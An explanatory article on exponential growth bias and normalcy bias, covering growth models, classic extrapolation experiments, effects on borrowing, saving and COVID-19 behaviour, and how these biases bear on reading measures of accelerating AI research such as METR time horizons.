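# Exponential growth bias and normalcy bias in judging compounding AI progress

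## Compounding growth and the two biases

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, as if it grew by constant amounts. Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate the chance or the effects of a disaster and to expect life to go on as usual. Economists and psychologists know exponential growth bias mainly from savings, debt and epidemics, while the term normalcy bias comes from research on disasters. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some measures of AI ability have compounded, and because AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors, which has no close precedent.

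A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year reaches 400 after two years, having risen by 200 in the second year. A forecaster who extends that rise in a straight line expects another 200 every year.

| Year | Actual value | Straight-line forecast made in year 2 | Forecast as a share of actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 19% |
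| 8 | 25,600 | 1,600 | 6% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 2,000 | 2% |

Linearization means replacing a compounding path with a straight line. The error is easy to miss at first because a forecast that is a quarter too low looks tolerable. Redrawing the line every year doesn't fix the problem. If a quantity doubles annually, a forecaster who always extends the latest year's rise will predict exactly three-quarters of the next year's value.

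Even people who write about the subject can slip. Nathan Meikle, a business professor, offers readers of the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and puts the doubled penny at "more than 184 billion dollars". The true figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much. (This may be a slip over the name of a large number, but nobody caught it before publication.)

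### Types of growth and how charts show them

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

x(t) = x₀ + bt

Here x₀ is the starting value, b is the amount added per period, and t is the number of periods. The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises per period. Under linear growth, this rate falls as the quantity grows. For example, adding 100 is a 100% rise from 100 but a 10% rise from 1,000.

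Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant, so the amounts get larger. With a growth rate g,

x(t) = x₀(1 + g)^t

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each period doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) periods, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 7% a year, this doubling time is a little over ten years. It does not depend on the starting value, so the tenth doubling takes as long as the first.

Under super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard equation that covers several of these cases, in which the speed of growth depends on the level already reached:

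dx/dt = kx^r

The constant k sets the pace. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1. When r is above 1, growth eventually exceeds every exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to r of about 1.15. The doubling times (6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on) add up to 60 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. No physical quantity does that, and Ord expects something to halt the real process before the equation's date arrives. Some super-exponential growth has no such date. If dx/dt = x log x, for example, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Ord uses "super-exponential" only for growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, but with only a few years of data, about all anyone can check is whether the percentage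 growth rate is rising.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K, tracing an S-shaped curve:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

While x is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is within 1% of its initial pace. When x reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved. Somebody who has only the early data will find it very hard to tell whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. They have to look outside the data for reasons to expect one, such as an epidemic running out of people to infect. Projecting exponential growth indefinitely is therefore a mistake too. Researchers have documented this opposite error, in which people extrapolate recent trends too far, among investors and others.

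The choice of chart affects which of these patterns a reader can see. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and the doubling quantity in the table looks nearly flat for years before it shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula shows what happens there:

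log x(t) = log x₀ + t log(1 + g)

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Super-exponential growth curves above that line, while linear and logistic growth curve below it. The term "linear trend" can mislead, because when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits one to the logarithm of an AI measure, the measure itself is growing exponentially.

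### What each bias is, and what it is not

In economics the usual definition of exponential growth bias comes from Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*: a tendency to linearize exponential functions when judging them intuitively. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, who trace the first published experiment to 1975, locate the fault in the neglect of compounding and give it a number. Their parameter α measures how accurate a person's perception is. For one unit growing at rate i over T periods, the person perceives

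(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

It is as if part of each period's interest compounded and the rest was set aside, earning nothing further. A person with α = 1 judges growth correctly, while a person with α = 0 sees it as a straight line. For the quantity that starts at 100 and doubles yearly, the correct value after ten years is 102,400. A person with α = 0 would estimate 1,100, and a person with α = 0.5 would estimate about 6,270, which is still too low by a factor of about 16.

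The formula implies that everyone gets the first period right, because nothing has compounded yet, so the error shows up only over longer spans. The error also depends on the length of the period a person thinks in. Doubling every year is the same as growing about 5.9% a month, but a person who ignores compounding and thinks in months will expect growth of 71% over the year instead of 100%. Levy and Tasoff distinguish this bias from bad arithmetic, such as underestimating a total because one cannot add.

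Exponential growth bias is an error in calculating the result of a process whose growth rate the person already knows and accepts, so a correct calculation removes the error if the person believes it. Normalcy bias is a failure to accept that an unfamiliar threat is real, and it can persist after a correct calculation. It can also occur where nothing is growing. A resident below a volcano may understand the geologists' forecast and still stay, because the mountain has been quiet for a lifetime and an eruption does not seem like something that happens there. Exponential growth bias can occur without any threat, as when a saver underestimates how much a pension will grow. The two can also combine, as when an official underestimates how large an epidemic will be next month and cannot picture the hospitals full.

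Household finance shows how exponential growth bias differs from optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of good events and underestimate that of bad ones. People who neglect compounding underestimate both how much they will owe on a loan and how much their savings will grow. Optimism could explain the first error, but it would push the savings estimate up.

Optimism bias and normalcy bias are harder to tell apart, since both make people underestimate the risk of a bad outcome. A smoker who accepts that smoking causes cancer but thinks their own chances are better than other people's shows optimism bias about a familiar danger. A person with normalcy bias barely considers the event because it lies outside their experience.

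Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. In the University of Kansas article, Meikle says that most people do not want machines to be smarter than humans, and so conclude that it will not happen. Meikle adds that motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous. Neglect of compounding always lowers an estimate of growth, but motivated reasoning can raise or lower it. An investor in an AI company may want to believe in fast progress as much as somebody whose job is at risk wants to doubt it.

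### AI research that accelerates itself

In self-accelerating AI research, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Much of the literature calls this recursive self-improvement, a phrase with no settled meaning. Ord uses it for anything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon fade. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer to ask when acceleration would sustain itself, continuing without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power.

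Their answer depends on how algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further improvement. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. The percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with outside inputs fixed, is called an elasticity. If it is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate rises. Suppose efficiency doubles and improvements then arrive 1.6 times as fast. AI has sped up research in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate has dropped by a fifth because the improvements now add to a base twice as large. A feedback loop therefore raises the growth rate only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and shortages of labor, data or computing power can weaken it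 later.

An intelligence explosion is the extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a lower threshold, defining it as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

The speed of progress does not directly show whether a research system is amplifying its own gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this amplification can start before any acceleration shows, and that progress can be rapid without it. A person judging AI progress has to read the trend, decide whether it has changed and why, and then act on the answer. These steps are worth keeping apart because people can get one right and fail at the next.

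**Reading the trend.** This takes a measure, and the best known is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. A one-minute task might be looking up a simple fact, and an eight-hour one rewriting a financial testing tool to run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated times for the rest. Models then attempted the same tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

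p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. The fit supplies β, which sets how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means an even chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports a stricter horizon at 80%. METR (2026) cautions that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, so a software horizon cannot be used for physical work.

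A natural measure of whether the trend has changed is the acceleration factor, the present rate of AI progress divided by its rate in an earlier reference period. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains that at a factor of 3, the progress that used to take a year takes four months. For a quantity that compounds, the factor applies to the exponent. If a doubling time falls from eight months to four, the factor is 2, but growth over a year goes from 2.8-fold to eightfold. The factor also depends on the reference period, so factors measured against different periods are not directly comparable. *Forecasting the Impacts* used 2018 to the start of 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used March 2024 to October 2025, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in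 2027* (2026).

The factor also doesn't show what caused the faster progress. A company can raise it without help from AI by buying computing power faster. The safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allows for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration as requiring both progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and a plausible case that automated research is responsible. Even if a factor of 2 does come from AI, it may reflect a one-time shift to a faster exponential rate. Growth would be super-exponential only if the factor kept rising.

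**Acting on the evidence.** A developer or government that accepts the evidence must still choose whether to slow down, add safeguards or wait for more data. Exponential growth bias mostly distorts projections of the trend, but normalcy bias can keep even someone who has projected it correctly from acting. Waiting is sometimes sensible, since early signals can be false and precautions have downsides. But people who assume linear growth underestimate how much a compounding capability can increase while they wait. If it doubles every four months, a six-month delay leaves decision-makers facing about 2.8 times the level that prompted their concern.

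## How people extrapolate exponential growth

Experimental evidence on exponential growth bias begins with *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), in which the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people five yearly values of a pollution index and asked them to continue the series by intuition. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 after five more years. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth. On this series, even a forecast of a fourteenfold rise over five years would be less than a tenth of the correct answer.

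Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized the answers in a formula. If x counts the years and b sets the pace, the true series is y = e^(bx), which multiplies by e^b every year. People answered as if it multiplied by

m × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people took into account, and m is a general willingness to name large numbers. (The original papers use α for m, but α now has another meaning in this field.) A perfect forecaster has m = 1 and β = 1. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs.

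With m = 1 and β = 0.20, the forecast for the series above is about 400. Raising m to 1.1 brings it to about 650. A straight line that continues the last year's rise of 93 for five more years reaches 613, so the typical participant did about as well as someone using linear extrapolation.

### Faster growth and more data points

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers varied both the pace of growth and the number of data points. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretches of growth as three, five or seven points. Growth from 3 to 148, for example, appeared as 3, 20, 148 in one version and as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 in another. Students had 20 seconds per problem to say what value the process would reach after another period of the same length if nothing held it back.

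The students' answers barely changed with the pace of growth. The correct answer was 55 times the last number shown in the slowest series and about 600 times in the fastest. Based on the lines Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers, students who saw five points named about 3 times the last number in the slowest series and 3.5 times in the fastest. Those answers were too low by a factor of nearly 20 in the slowest series and more than 170 in the fastest.

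Extra data made the forecasts worse. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those of students who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighboring numbers, which are smaller when more points cover the same stretch. The students with three points were no more sensitive to growth, since β was close to zero in every group, but they had a stronger feeling that the answer would be large. Wagenaar and Timmers had already seen the same pattern with displays that used no numbers, and they published three further experiments in 1979 as *The pond-and-duckweed problem*. Checking a growing quantity more often may therefore do little to help people see its growth.

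These series grew far faster than any savings account. *Intuition and exponential growth* used a slower process, the spread of a disease, and told participants the growth rate. Both of its correct answers correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days.

| Daily growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Median as a share of correct | Participants who were biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 12,923 | 5,000 | 39% | 65% |
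| 26% | 999,253 | 15,000 | 1.5% | 90% |

The same pattern appears here. When the disease spread faster, more people were wrong, and the typical error was much larger. (Fewer were wrong when the question gave a doubling time instead of a percentage.)

### Two formulas for the bias

Stango and Zinman carried the idea of a shrunken exponent into household finance. Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and multiplies by c each period. Leaving out the factor m, a biased person perceives

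x₀c^(βt)

with β below 1. Levy and Tasoff use α instead, the accuracy parameter that runs from 0 for a straight line to 1 for correct perception. If the growth rate is i₁ in the first period, i₂ in the second and so on, their general formula for the perceived value of one unit is

∏(1 + αi) + Σ(1 − α)i

The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms for all periods together, and Σ adds them up.

For example, with ten doublings and α = 0.5, the product is 1.5^10, or about 57.7, and the sum adds 10 × 0.5 = 5. The total is about 63 times the starting value instead of 1,024.

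| | After 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| α = 0.6 | 2 | 12.5 | 114 |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 10.1 | 63 |
| α = 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Shrunken exponent, β = 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| Shrunken exponent, β = 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |

After ten doublings, a person with α = 0.6 perceives a ninth of the true value, although 0.6 might sound more right than wrong. The shortfall keeps growing because, in the long run, their estimate grows exponentially at too low a rate.

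Levy and Tasoff had several reasons for dropping the shrunken exponent. It implies that people misjudge growth over even one period, but three quarters of their sample got one period exactly right. Also, no value of β corresponds to treating compound interest as simple interest, as about a third of their sample did. The two formulas also differ for fluctuating growth. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original value. A person with α = 0 thinks the two changes cancel out, and Levy and Tasoff found that people do lean toward the plain average of the rates.

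The evidence on shrinking quantities seems to conflict. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. A person with α = 0 expects 50%, which is too low, while a shrunken exponent gives an estimate that is too high. Levy and Tasoff found that people estimate too low, but when Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, most of the forecasts were too high.

The speed of the decline may explain the difference. Timmers and Wagenaar's slowest series fell by about 10% a year. The values they fitted for the median student imply a forecast of 50% after five years, when the correct figure was 61%. That forecast is too low, which is the same direction of error as in Levy and Tasoff. For a series that halved every year, the same fitted values imply a forecast that is too high, at 10% when the correct figure was 3%. Neither formula produces both errors with a single fixed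 parameter.

The disease experiment also suggests that α may not be a fixed trait. Plugging the median answers into Levy and Tasoff's formula gives an α of about 0.5 at 9% daily growth but only about 0.3 at 26%. So an α measured on savings questions could understate how badly the same person would misjudge something that doubles every few days.

### Rival explanations

One possible explanation for these answers is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a number in front of them, usually the latest value, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. This would explain why students' estimates were a few times the last number, almost regardless of the growth rate. It also fits the results Timmers and Wagenaar got when they inverted the problem. They took the idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had found that people estimate the product 8 × 7 ×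 6 × ... × 1 much more accurately than 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8, because the large early products lead them toward a large answer.

Growth can often be expressed as a decline too. A rising population, for example, means fewer square miles per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 21 declining series to 35 students at Utrecht. The best quarter of those who forecast a value got it right, and the median student accounted for more than half of the exponent. A series that falls from 22,026 to 403 in five values should reach about 3 five years later. Most of the decline has already happened, so even a poor guess between 403 and zero is off by at most about 400.

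In another experiment, 27 students compared pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same point. In 67% of the comparisons, they expected the curve with the negative exponent, which is steepest early on, to get there first. Here too, people did better when they had already seen most of the change.

Anchoring does not easily explain how people extrapolate linear growth, however. Someone who always stops too close to the last value should underestimate linear growth as well. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but often underestimated exponential trends.

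Additive thinking explains that contrast directly. On this account, people extend a series by adding when they should multiply. The clearest evidence comes from problems that state the growth rate. Asked what 7% growth does over ten periods, many people give an answer closer to 70% than to the correct 97%. Shoppers make the same mistake when they read a 20% discount followed by a further 25% as 45% off, when it is 40%. A third of Levy and Tasoff's sample treated compound interest as simple interest. This is hard to explain by anchoring, which would scatter answers below the correct value instead of concentrating them at the simple-interest value. Even estimates of past growth can be nearly linear. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants who estimated recent case counts gave numbers that were too high for the early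 days and too low for the latest ones.

Additive thinking explains people's forecasts less well when they see only a series of numbers. The psychologist Gregory Jones suggested that people fit the simplest polynomial, a curve built from powers of x, that passes through all the points. The 1978 experiment can test both this idea and the simpler one that people extend the latest rise. The true value for the series from 3 to 148 was about 8,100, and the students' forecasts below come from Wagenaar and Timmers' fitted lines.

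| Data points shown | Students' forecast | Extending the latest rise | Simplest polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 780 | 404 | 737 |
| 5 | 440 | 520 | 2,625 |
| 7 | 320 | 580 | 4,035 |

Both additive methods give higher forecasts when there are more points, but the students' forecasts fell as points were added. A line drawn from the first point to the last would give 293 in every case, which is close to the students' forecast for seven points but not for three.

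Falling series also fit this account poorly. Extending the last drop, from 1,097 to 403, would take the next value below zero, yet most students underestimated how fast the series would fall. They may have started with a straight line and corrected it when it passed zero, but this experiment could not detect that. Wagenaar and Timmers' best evidence against additive thinking came from earlier experiments in which people extrapolated one year at a time and applied the same multiplier at every step. If they had been adding a constant amount, the multiplier would have shrunk as the numbers grew.

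When growth is random, people can also confuse the average outcome with the typical one. In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) described an asset worth 10,000 that would rise by 70% or fall by 60% in each of 12 periods, with equal chances. Participants won €20 if a simulated final value landed in the range they bet on. The most popular range, chosen by 43%, was 12,800 to 19,200. Only 6% chose the lowest range, up to 6,400, although the asset had an 80% chance of ending there.

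A rise multiplies the value by 1.7 and a fall multiplies it by 0.4, so one of each leaves 68% of the value. The median path has six of each and turns 10,000 into 989. A few paths reach enormous values and pull the mean up to about 18,000. People who bet on the middle range may have been thinking of the mean. But somebody who adds percentages would make the same bet, because the average change is a 5% gain, and adding 12 of those to 10,000 gives 16,000.

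The main experiment, with 127 students in Berlin, used four assets with a starting price of 100 to distinguish between these explanations. Students had to name each asset's most likely final price, which for these assets is also the median.

| Possible changes per period | Correct median | Answer of someone who reports the mean | Answer of someone who adds percentages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +70% or −60% | 10 | 180 | 160 |
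| +40% or −30% | 89 | 180 | 160 |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 179 | 180 | 160 |
| +80% or +10% | 6,025 | 8,638 | 640 |

The last asset is the most informative because a person who compounds correctly but confuses the mean with the median would guess too high, while a person who adds percentages would guess far too low. Ensthaler and colleagues found that about 90% of participants overestimated the median when returns were very volatile, and that participants underestimated it when average growth was high. Adding percentages can produce both errors, but confusing the mean with the median can produce only the overestimate. Participants also expected too narrow a spread of outcomes, which is consistent with adding percentages.

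Different tasks probably lead people into different mistakes. Many people who are given a growth rate simply multiply it by the number of periods, ignoring compounding. When people see only a series of numbers, they have to work out the growth rate first, and they seem to settle on a modest multiple of the last number. Forecasters who follow a technology usually start with a series, so the large errors in the Wagenaar experiments may be more relevant to them than the errors on interest-rate questions.

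### How common the bias is, and who notices it

The best estimates of α come from Levy and Tasoff, who asked a representative sample of the US population ten questions each about the relative value of two assets and paid them for accuracy. The median α was 0.6, about a third of people had an α of zero, and 96% were below 1. A 2012 draft of the paper put the median at 0.53, also with about a third at zero. Participants answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend, so the bias persists even when the correct answer is easy to get.

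On questions about an account with regular contributions, a third of the answers were below the sum of the contributions alone, so compounding was not the only difficulty. Levy and Tasoff caution that individual estimates of α contain considerable measurement error, so the overall distribution is more reliable than any one person's score.

People who know that they are bad at this can get help. To find out whether they do know, Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, gave 96 students 32 questions about compounding and forbade calculators. The payment for one randomly chosen question was, in dollars,

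25 − 100(1 − r/c)²

where r is the student's answer and c is the correct one. An answer that was 20% off earned $21, and one that was off by half or more earned nothing. For each question, students also stated how much they would pay to receive the correct answer.

The average α was 0.65. Students without help earned an average of $11.33 out of a possible $25, so the correct answer was worth another $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and those with the lowest α tended to be the most overconfident. Levy and Tasoff may have understated this overconfidence, because the instructions required every student to work out beforehand that a person who expected to earn $9.50 should bid $15.50, which could have raised their own bids.

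The students also offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their answers. They overestimated how well they would do both with it and without it. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) likewise found that people's willingness to pay for help with arithmetic had little to do with how much the help would benefit them. The paper separates arithmetic slips from misunderstandings of compounding, and a calculator helps only with the slips. These findings make it doubtful that the people who most need correcting will ask for it.

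Education and experience protect against this bias less than one might hope. In the US sample, α had no correlation with age or education. In the 1975 experiments, experience mainly raised m, the willingness to name large numbers, and did not change β. Experienced forecasters of this kind get closer to the truth on average because they guess higher, but they may still fail to tell fast growth from very fast growth. There is little evidence on professionals who work with growth rates every day, and some of them may do much better. In Levy and Tasoff's sample of the general public, 4% did not underestimate compounding at all.

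### A flaw in the early evidence

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, the legal scholar Hamann (2022) argues that one of the field's founding studies is "seriously flawed", although researchers increasingly cite it. Hamann presents the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential dynamics. The paper's significance statement does not name the study, but describes it as a seminal experiment on how laypeople extrapolate growth. This best fits Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), the first published experiment on the subject and the one that later authors routinely cite first.

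If so, the most quoted numbers in the field deserve caution, including the β of 0.20 and the finding that two thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct one. The later Wagenaar papers are not fully independent either, because they fit the same model. The correct answer used in their scoring also depends on how the question is read. After five yearly observations, "another five years" could mean four further steps or five, so for the series that ends at 148 the correct answer is either about 8,100 or about 22,000. A forecast of a few hundred is much too low either way. Comparisons between groups are safer than the absolute errors, because students who saw three points and students who saw seven had the same target.

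Studies that don't rely on the 1975 data also found the bias. Levy and Tasoff used different questions and a different model, and paid participants for accuracy. Ensthaler and colleagues found the bias in random growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants strongly underestimated epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was often in the news. The disease experiment with 26% daily growth provides independent evidence that the errors can be very large.

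## Effects on borrowing, saving and epidemic behavior

People who get compounding wrong on a quiz may still make good decisions in practice. A borrower, for example, can read the interest rate in the contract, compare offers or ask someone who knows. In theory, underestimating how fast savings grow could lead someone to save less, because saving seems pointless, or more, because reaching their goal seems to require more money.

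### Borrowing

In 1983, interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of US households, asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly installments. People guessed the total they would repay, then the interest rate it implied. The most common total was $1,200. The annual rate on that loan is about 35% rather than 20%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and owes, on average, little more than half of the original $1,000.

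Stango and Zinman compared the two answers in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early draft of their work on this survey. The payment totals people gave implied a median rate of 43%, but the median rate they stated was 18%. More than 99% of the errors were underestimates. The pattern would remain even if the simple 20% answer were counted as correct, because about ten times as many people answered below 20% as above it.

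This is an imperfect measure of exponential growth bias. Little interest compounds within a year, and the main mistake is forgetting that the debt shrinks as it is repaid. Most people also seem to have stated a familiar market rate, whatever total they had guessed. Households with large measured errors are therefore mostly those that guessed a high total, which could reflect ignorance of what credit costs.

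Even so, the measure predicted borrowing. The table compares households that stated roughly the right rate with households that understated it by more than 50 percentage points.

| | Most accurate | Least accurate | Gap after controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed for a recent purchase of $500 or more | 29% | 49% | 12 points |
| Carries a credit card balance | 42% | 54% | 4 points, not statistically significant |

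The controls include income, assets, home ownership, education, occupation, age and race. They matter a lot because the most accurate households had about 2.6 times the net worth of the least accurate. When Stango and Zinman grouped everyone with an error above ten points together, they were 6 to 7 points more likely to borrow in either way, and both differences were statistically significant.

Stango and Zinman (2009) report that more-biased households borrow more, save less and favor shorter maturities, after controlling for household characteristics. According to Levy and Tasoff, these households also held less of their wealth in stocks, but had no more long-term debt relative to their income.

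None of this shows that the bias causes the borrowing. An impatient person may borrow freely and also never bother to learn how interest works. Stango and Zinman accept that their measure could reflect impatience, but they think some other confounds would hide a relationship instead of creating one. For example, frequent borrowers get more practice with loans, which should make them more accurate.

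A wrong answer on the survey also does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. Elliehausen, in *Behavioral Economics, Financial Literacy*, points out that many consumers compare monthly payments, which works when the loans have the same amount and number of payments but not when their lengths differ. Paying $60 a month for two years on a $1,000 loan looks cheaper than paying $100 a month for one year, but the annual rate is about 38% instead of 35%.

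Lenders can exploit this bias by advertising low payments without stating the interest rate. The US Truth in Lending Act requires them to disclose the rate, but regulators have enforced the law more strictly for some lenders and periods than for others. Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes*, used those differences to compare loans within the same households. Weak enforcement widened the gap in interest rates between more-biased and less-biased households. This is better evidence of cause than the borrowing figures, because a household's lasting traits, such as impatience, do not change with enforcement. It also suggests that a clearly stated rate protects people who cannot calculate it themselves.

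Financial advice also seems to help. In the 2009 paper, more-biased households used it more and benefited more from it. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory finding that biased people undervalue help, although people may hire an adviser without doubting their own arithmetic.

### Retirement savings

Retirement savings can compound for decades. For *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (2018), Goda, Levy and colleagues surveyed 2,315 US adults from two online panels and weighted the answers to represent the country. They estimated each person's α (1 for judging compounding correctly, 0 for ignoring it) from five questions that paid up to $3 each. The average α was 0.55. Participants could use any help they liked, and 38% used a calculator.

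The researchers then estimated how much more a person with α = 1 would have saved by age 65 than a person with α = 0.

| Characteristics held constant | Difference in retirement savings at 65 |
| --- | --- |
| Age, sex, family, race, state, attitude to risk and time preferences | $77,224 |
| The same, plus education, income and retirement status | $47,568 |
| The same, plus financial literacy and cognitive ability | $40,448 |

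On the last estimate, a one-standard-deviation difference in α (0.49) is associated with a difference of about $20,000 in savings, or 11% of the average for people in their sixties. Saving an extra $13 a month from age 25 at 5% interest would produce that difference, so small decisions could account for it.

Goda and colleagues did not find evidence of those decisions, however. People with a low α did not contribute less to their retirement plans or invest the money differently. They also did not have less in other savings or a lower net worth. The link between α and savings was no longer statistically significant when the researchers estimated percentage differences instead of dollar differences, using the full set of controls and survey weights. The link held mainly among people with above-average incomes, who have more to save. People with a low α were somewhat more likely to have taken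 out a payday loan, but that evidence was weak.

The true relationship could also be larger than these estimates. When people took the α questions twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.21, and such noise usually makes a real relationship look weaker. In an earlier version of the work, *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, Goda, Levy and colleagues calculated that savings would rise by 12% if nobody had exponential growth bias or present bias (the tendency to give too much weight to the present), or by as much as 70% after a correction for noise. Both figures assume that the biases cause the shortfall. In a 2012 draft, Levy and Tasoff found that people with α = 1 had 62% more savings than people of similar income, education and age with α = 0.

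Causation could run the other way if people with money to save learn about compounding by saving. People with higher incomes should then have a higher α, but Goda and colleagues found almost no relationship with income, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Foltice and Langer (2015) found in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters* that US undergraduates already in debt were more biased, but the direction of causation is unclear there too.

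In a draft paper, Levy and Tasoff use a simulated lifetime of earning and spending to test whether exponential growth bias causes overspending. At 9% interest, $100 today grows to $237 in ten years, but a person who ignores compounding expects only $190. That person would prefer a promise of $237 in ten years to $100 now, although the two are worth the same. Such people should therefore overestimate their wealth when most of their income comes later, and spend too much early on. Participants did overspend early, and many went bankrupt. The problem was far worse when their income arrived late. Since the experimenters chose when income arrived, participants' own finances cannot explain the difference. Levy and Tasoff found no sign that participants learned during the experiment.

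Real savers have even less chance to learn, because they retire only once. Their estimates improve as retirement approaches because fewer years of compounding remain, but by then new savings have little time to grow.

### Epidemics

Feedback is much faster in an epidemic, where a forecast for next week can turn out wrong within days. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar recruited 334 people in 43 countries through an online work platform early in the pandemic. Participants saw three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and predicted the next two. They could earn a bonus for an answer within 5% of the actual count.

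| | Actual cases | Median prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early phase, week 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early phase, week 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later phase, week 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later phase, week 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

Banerjee and colleagues measured the bias as the share of growth that a person missed, using logarithms of the case counts. A score of 0 means a correct prediction, and a score of 1 means expecting no growth. The median score was 0.42 for week 4 and 0.46 for week 5, so the typical participant captured more than half of the exponent, compared with about a fifth in Wagenaar's early experiments. People expected the curve to bend upward, but their forecasts were still far too low.

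When participants estimated the current number of cases in their own country, the median answer was almost exactly right, but their predictions for a week later missed about half of the growth. Lack of information was therefore not the main problem.

Participants also reported how often they had washed their hands, stayed at home, avoided gatherings and taken other precautions in the past week. Those with more bias reported following the rules less. They were also more tolerant of people who broke the rules and more satisfied with their government's response. The researchers controlled for age, gender, health, education, income, the number of cases in the country and how effective people thought the precautions were.

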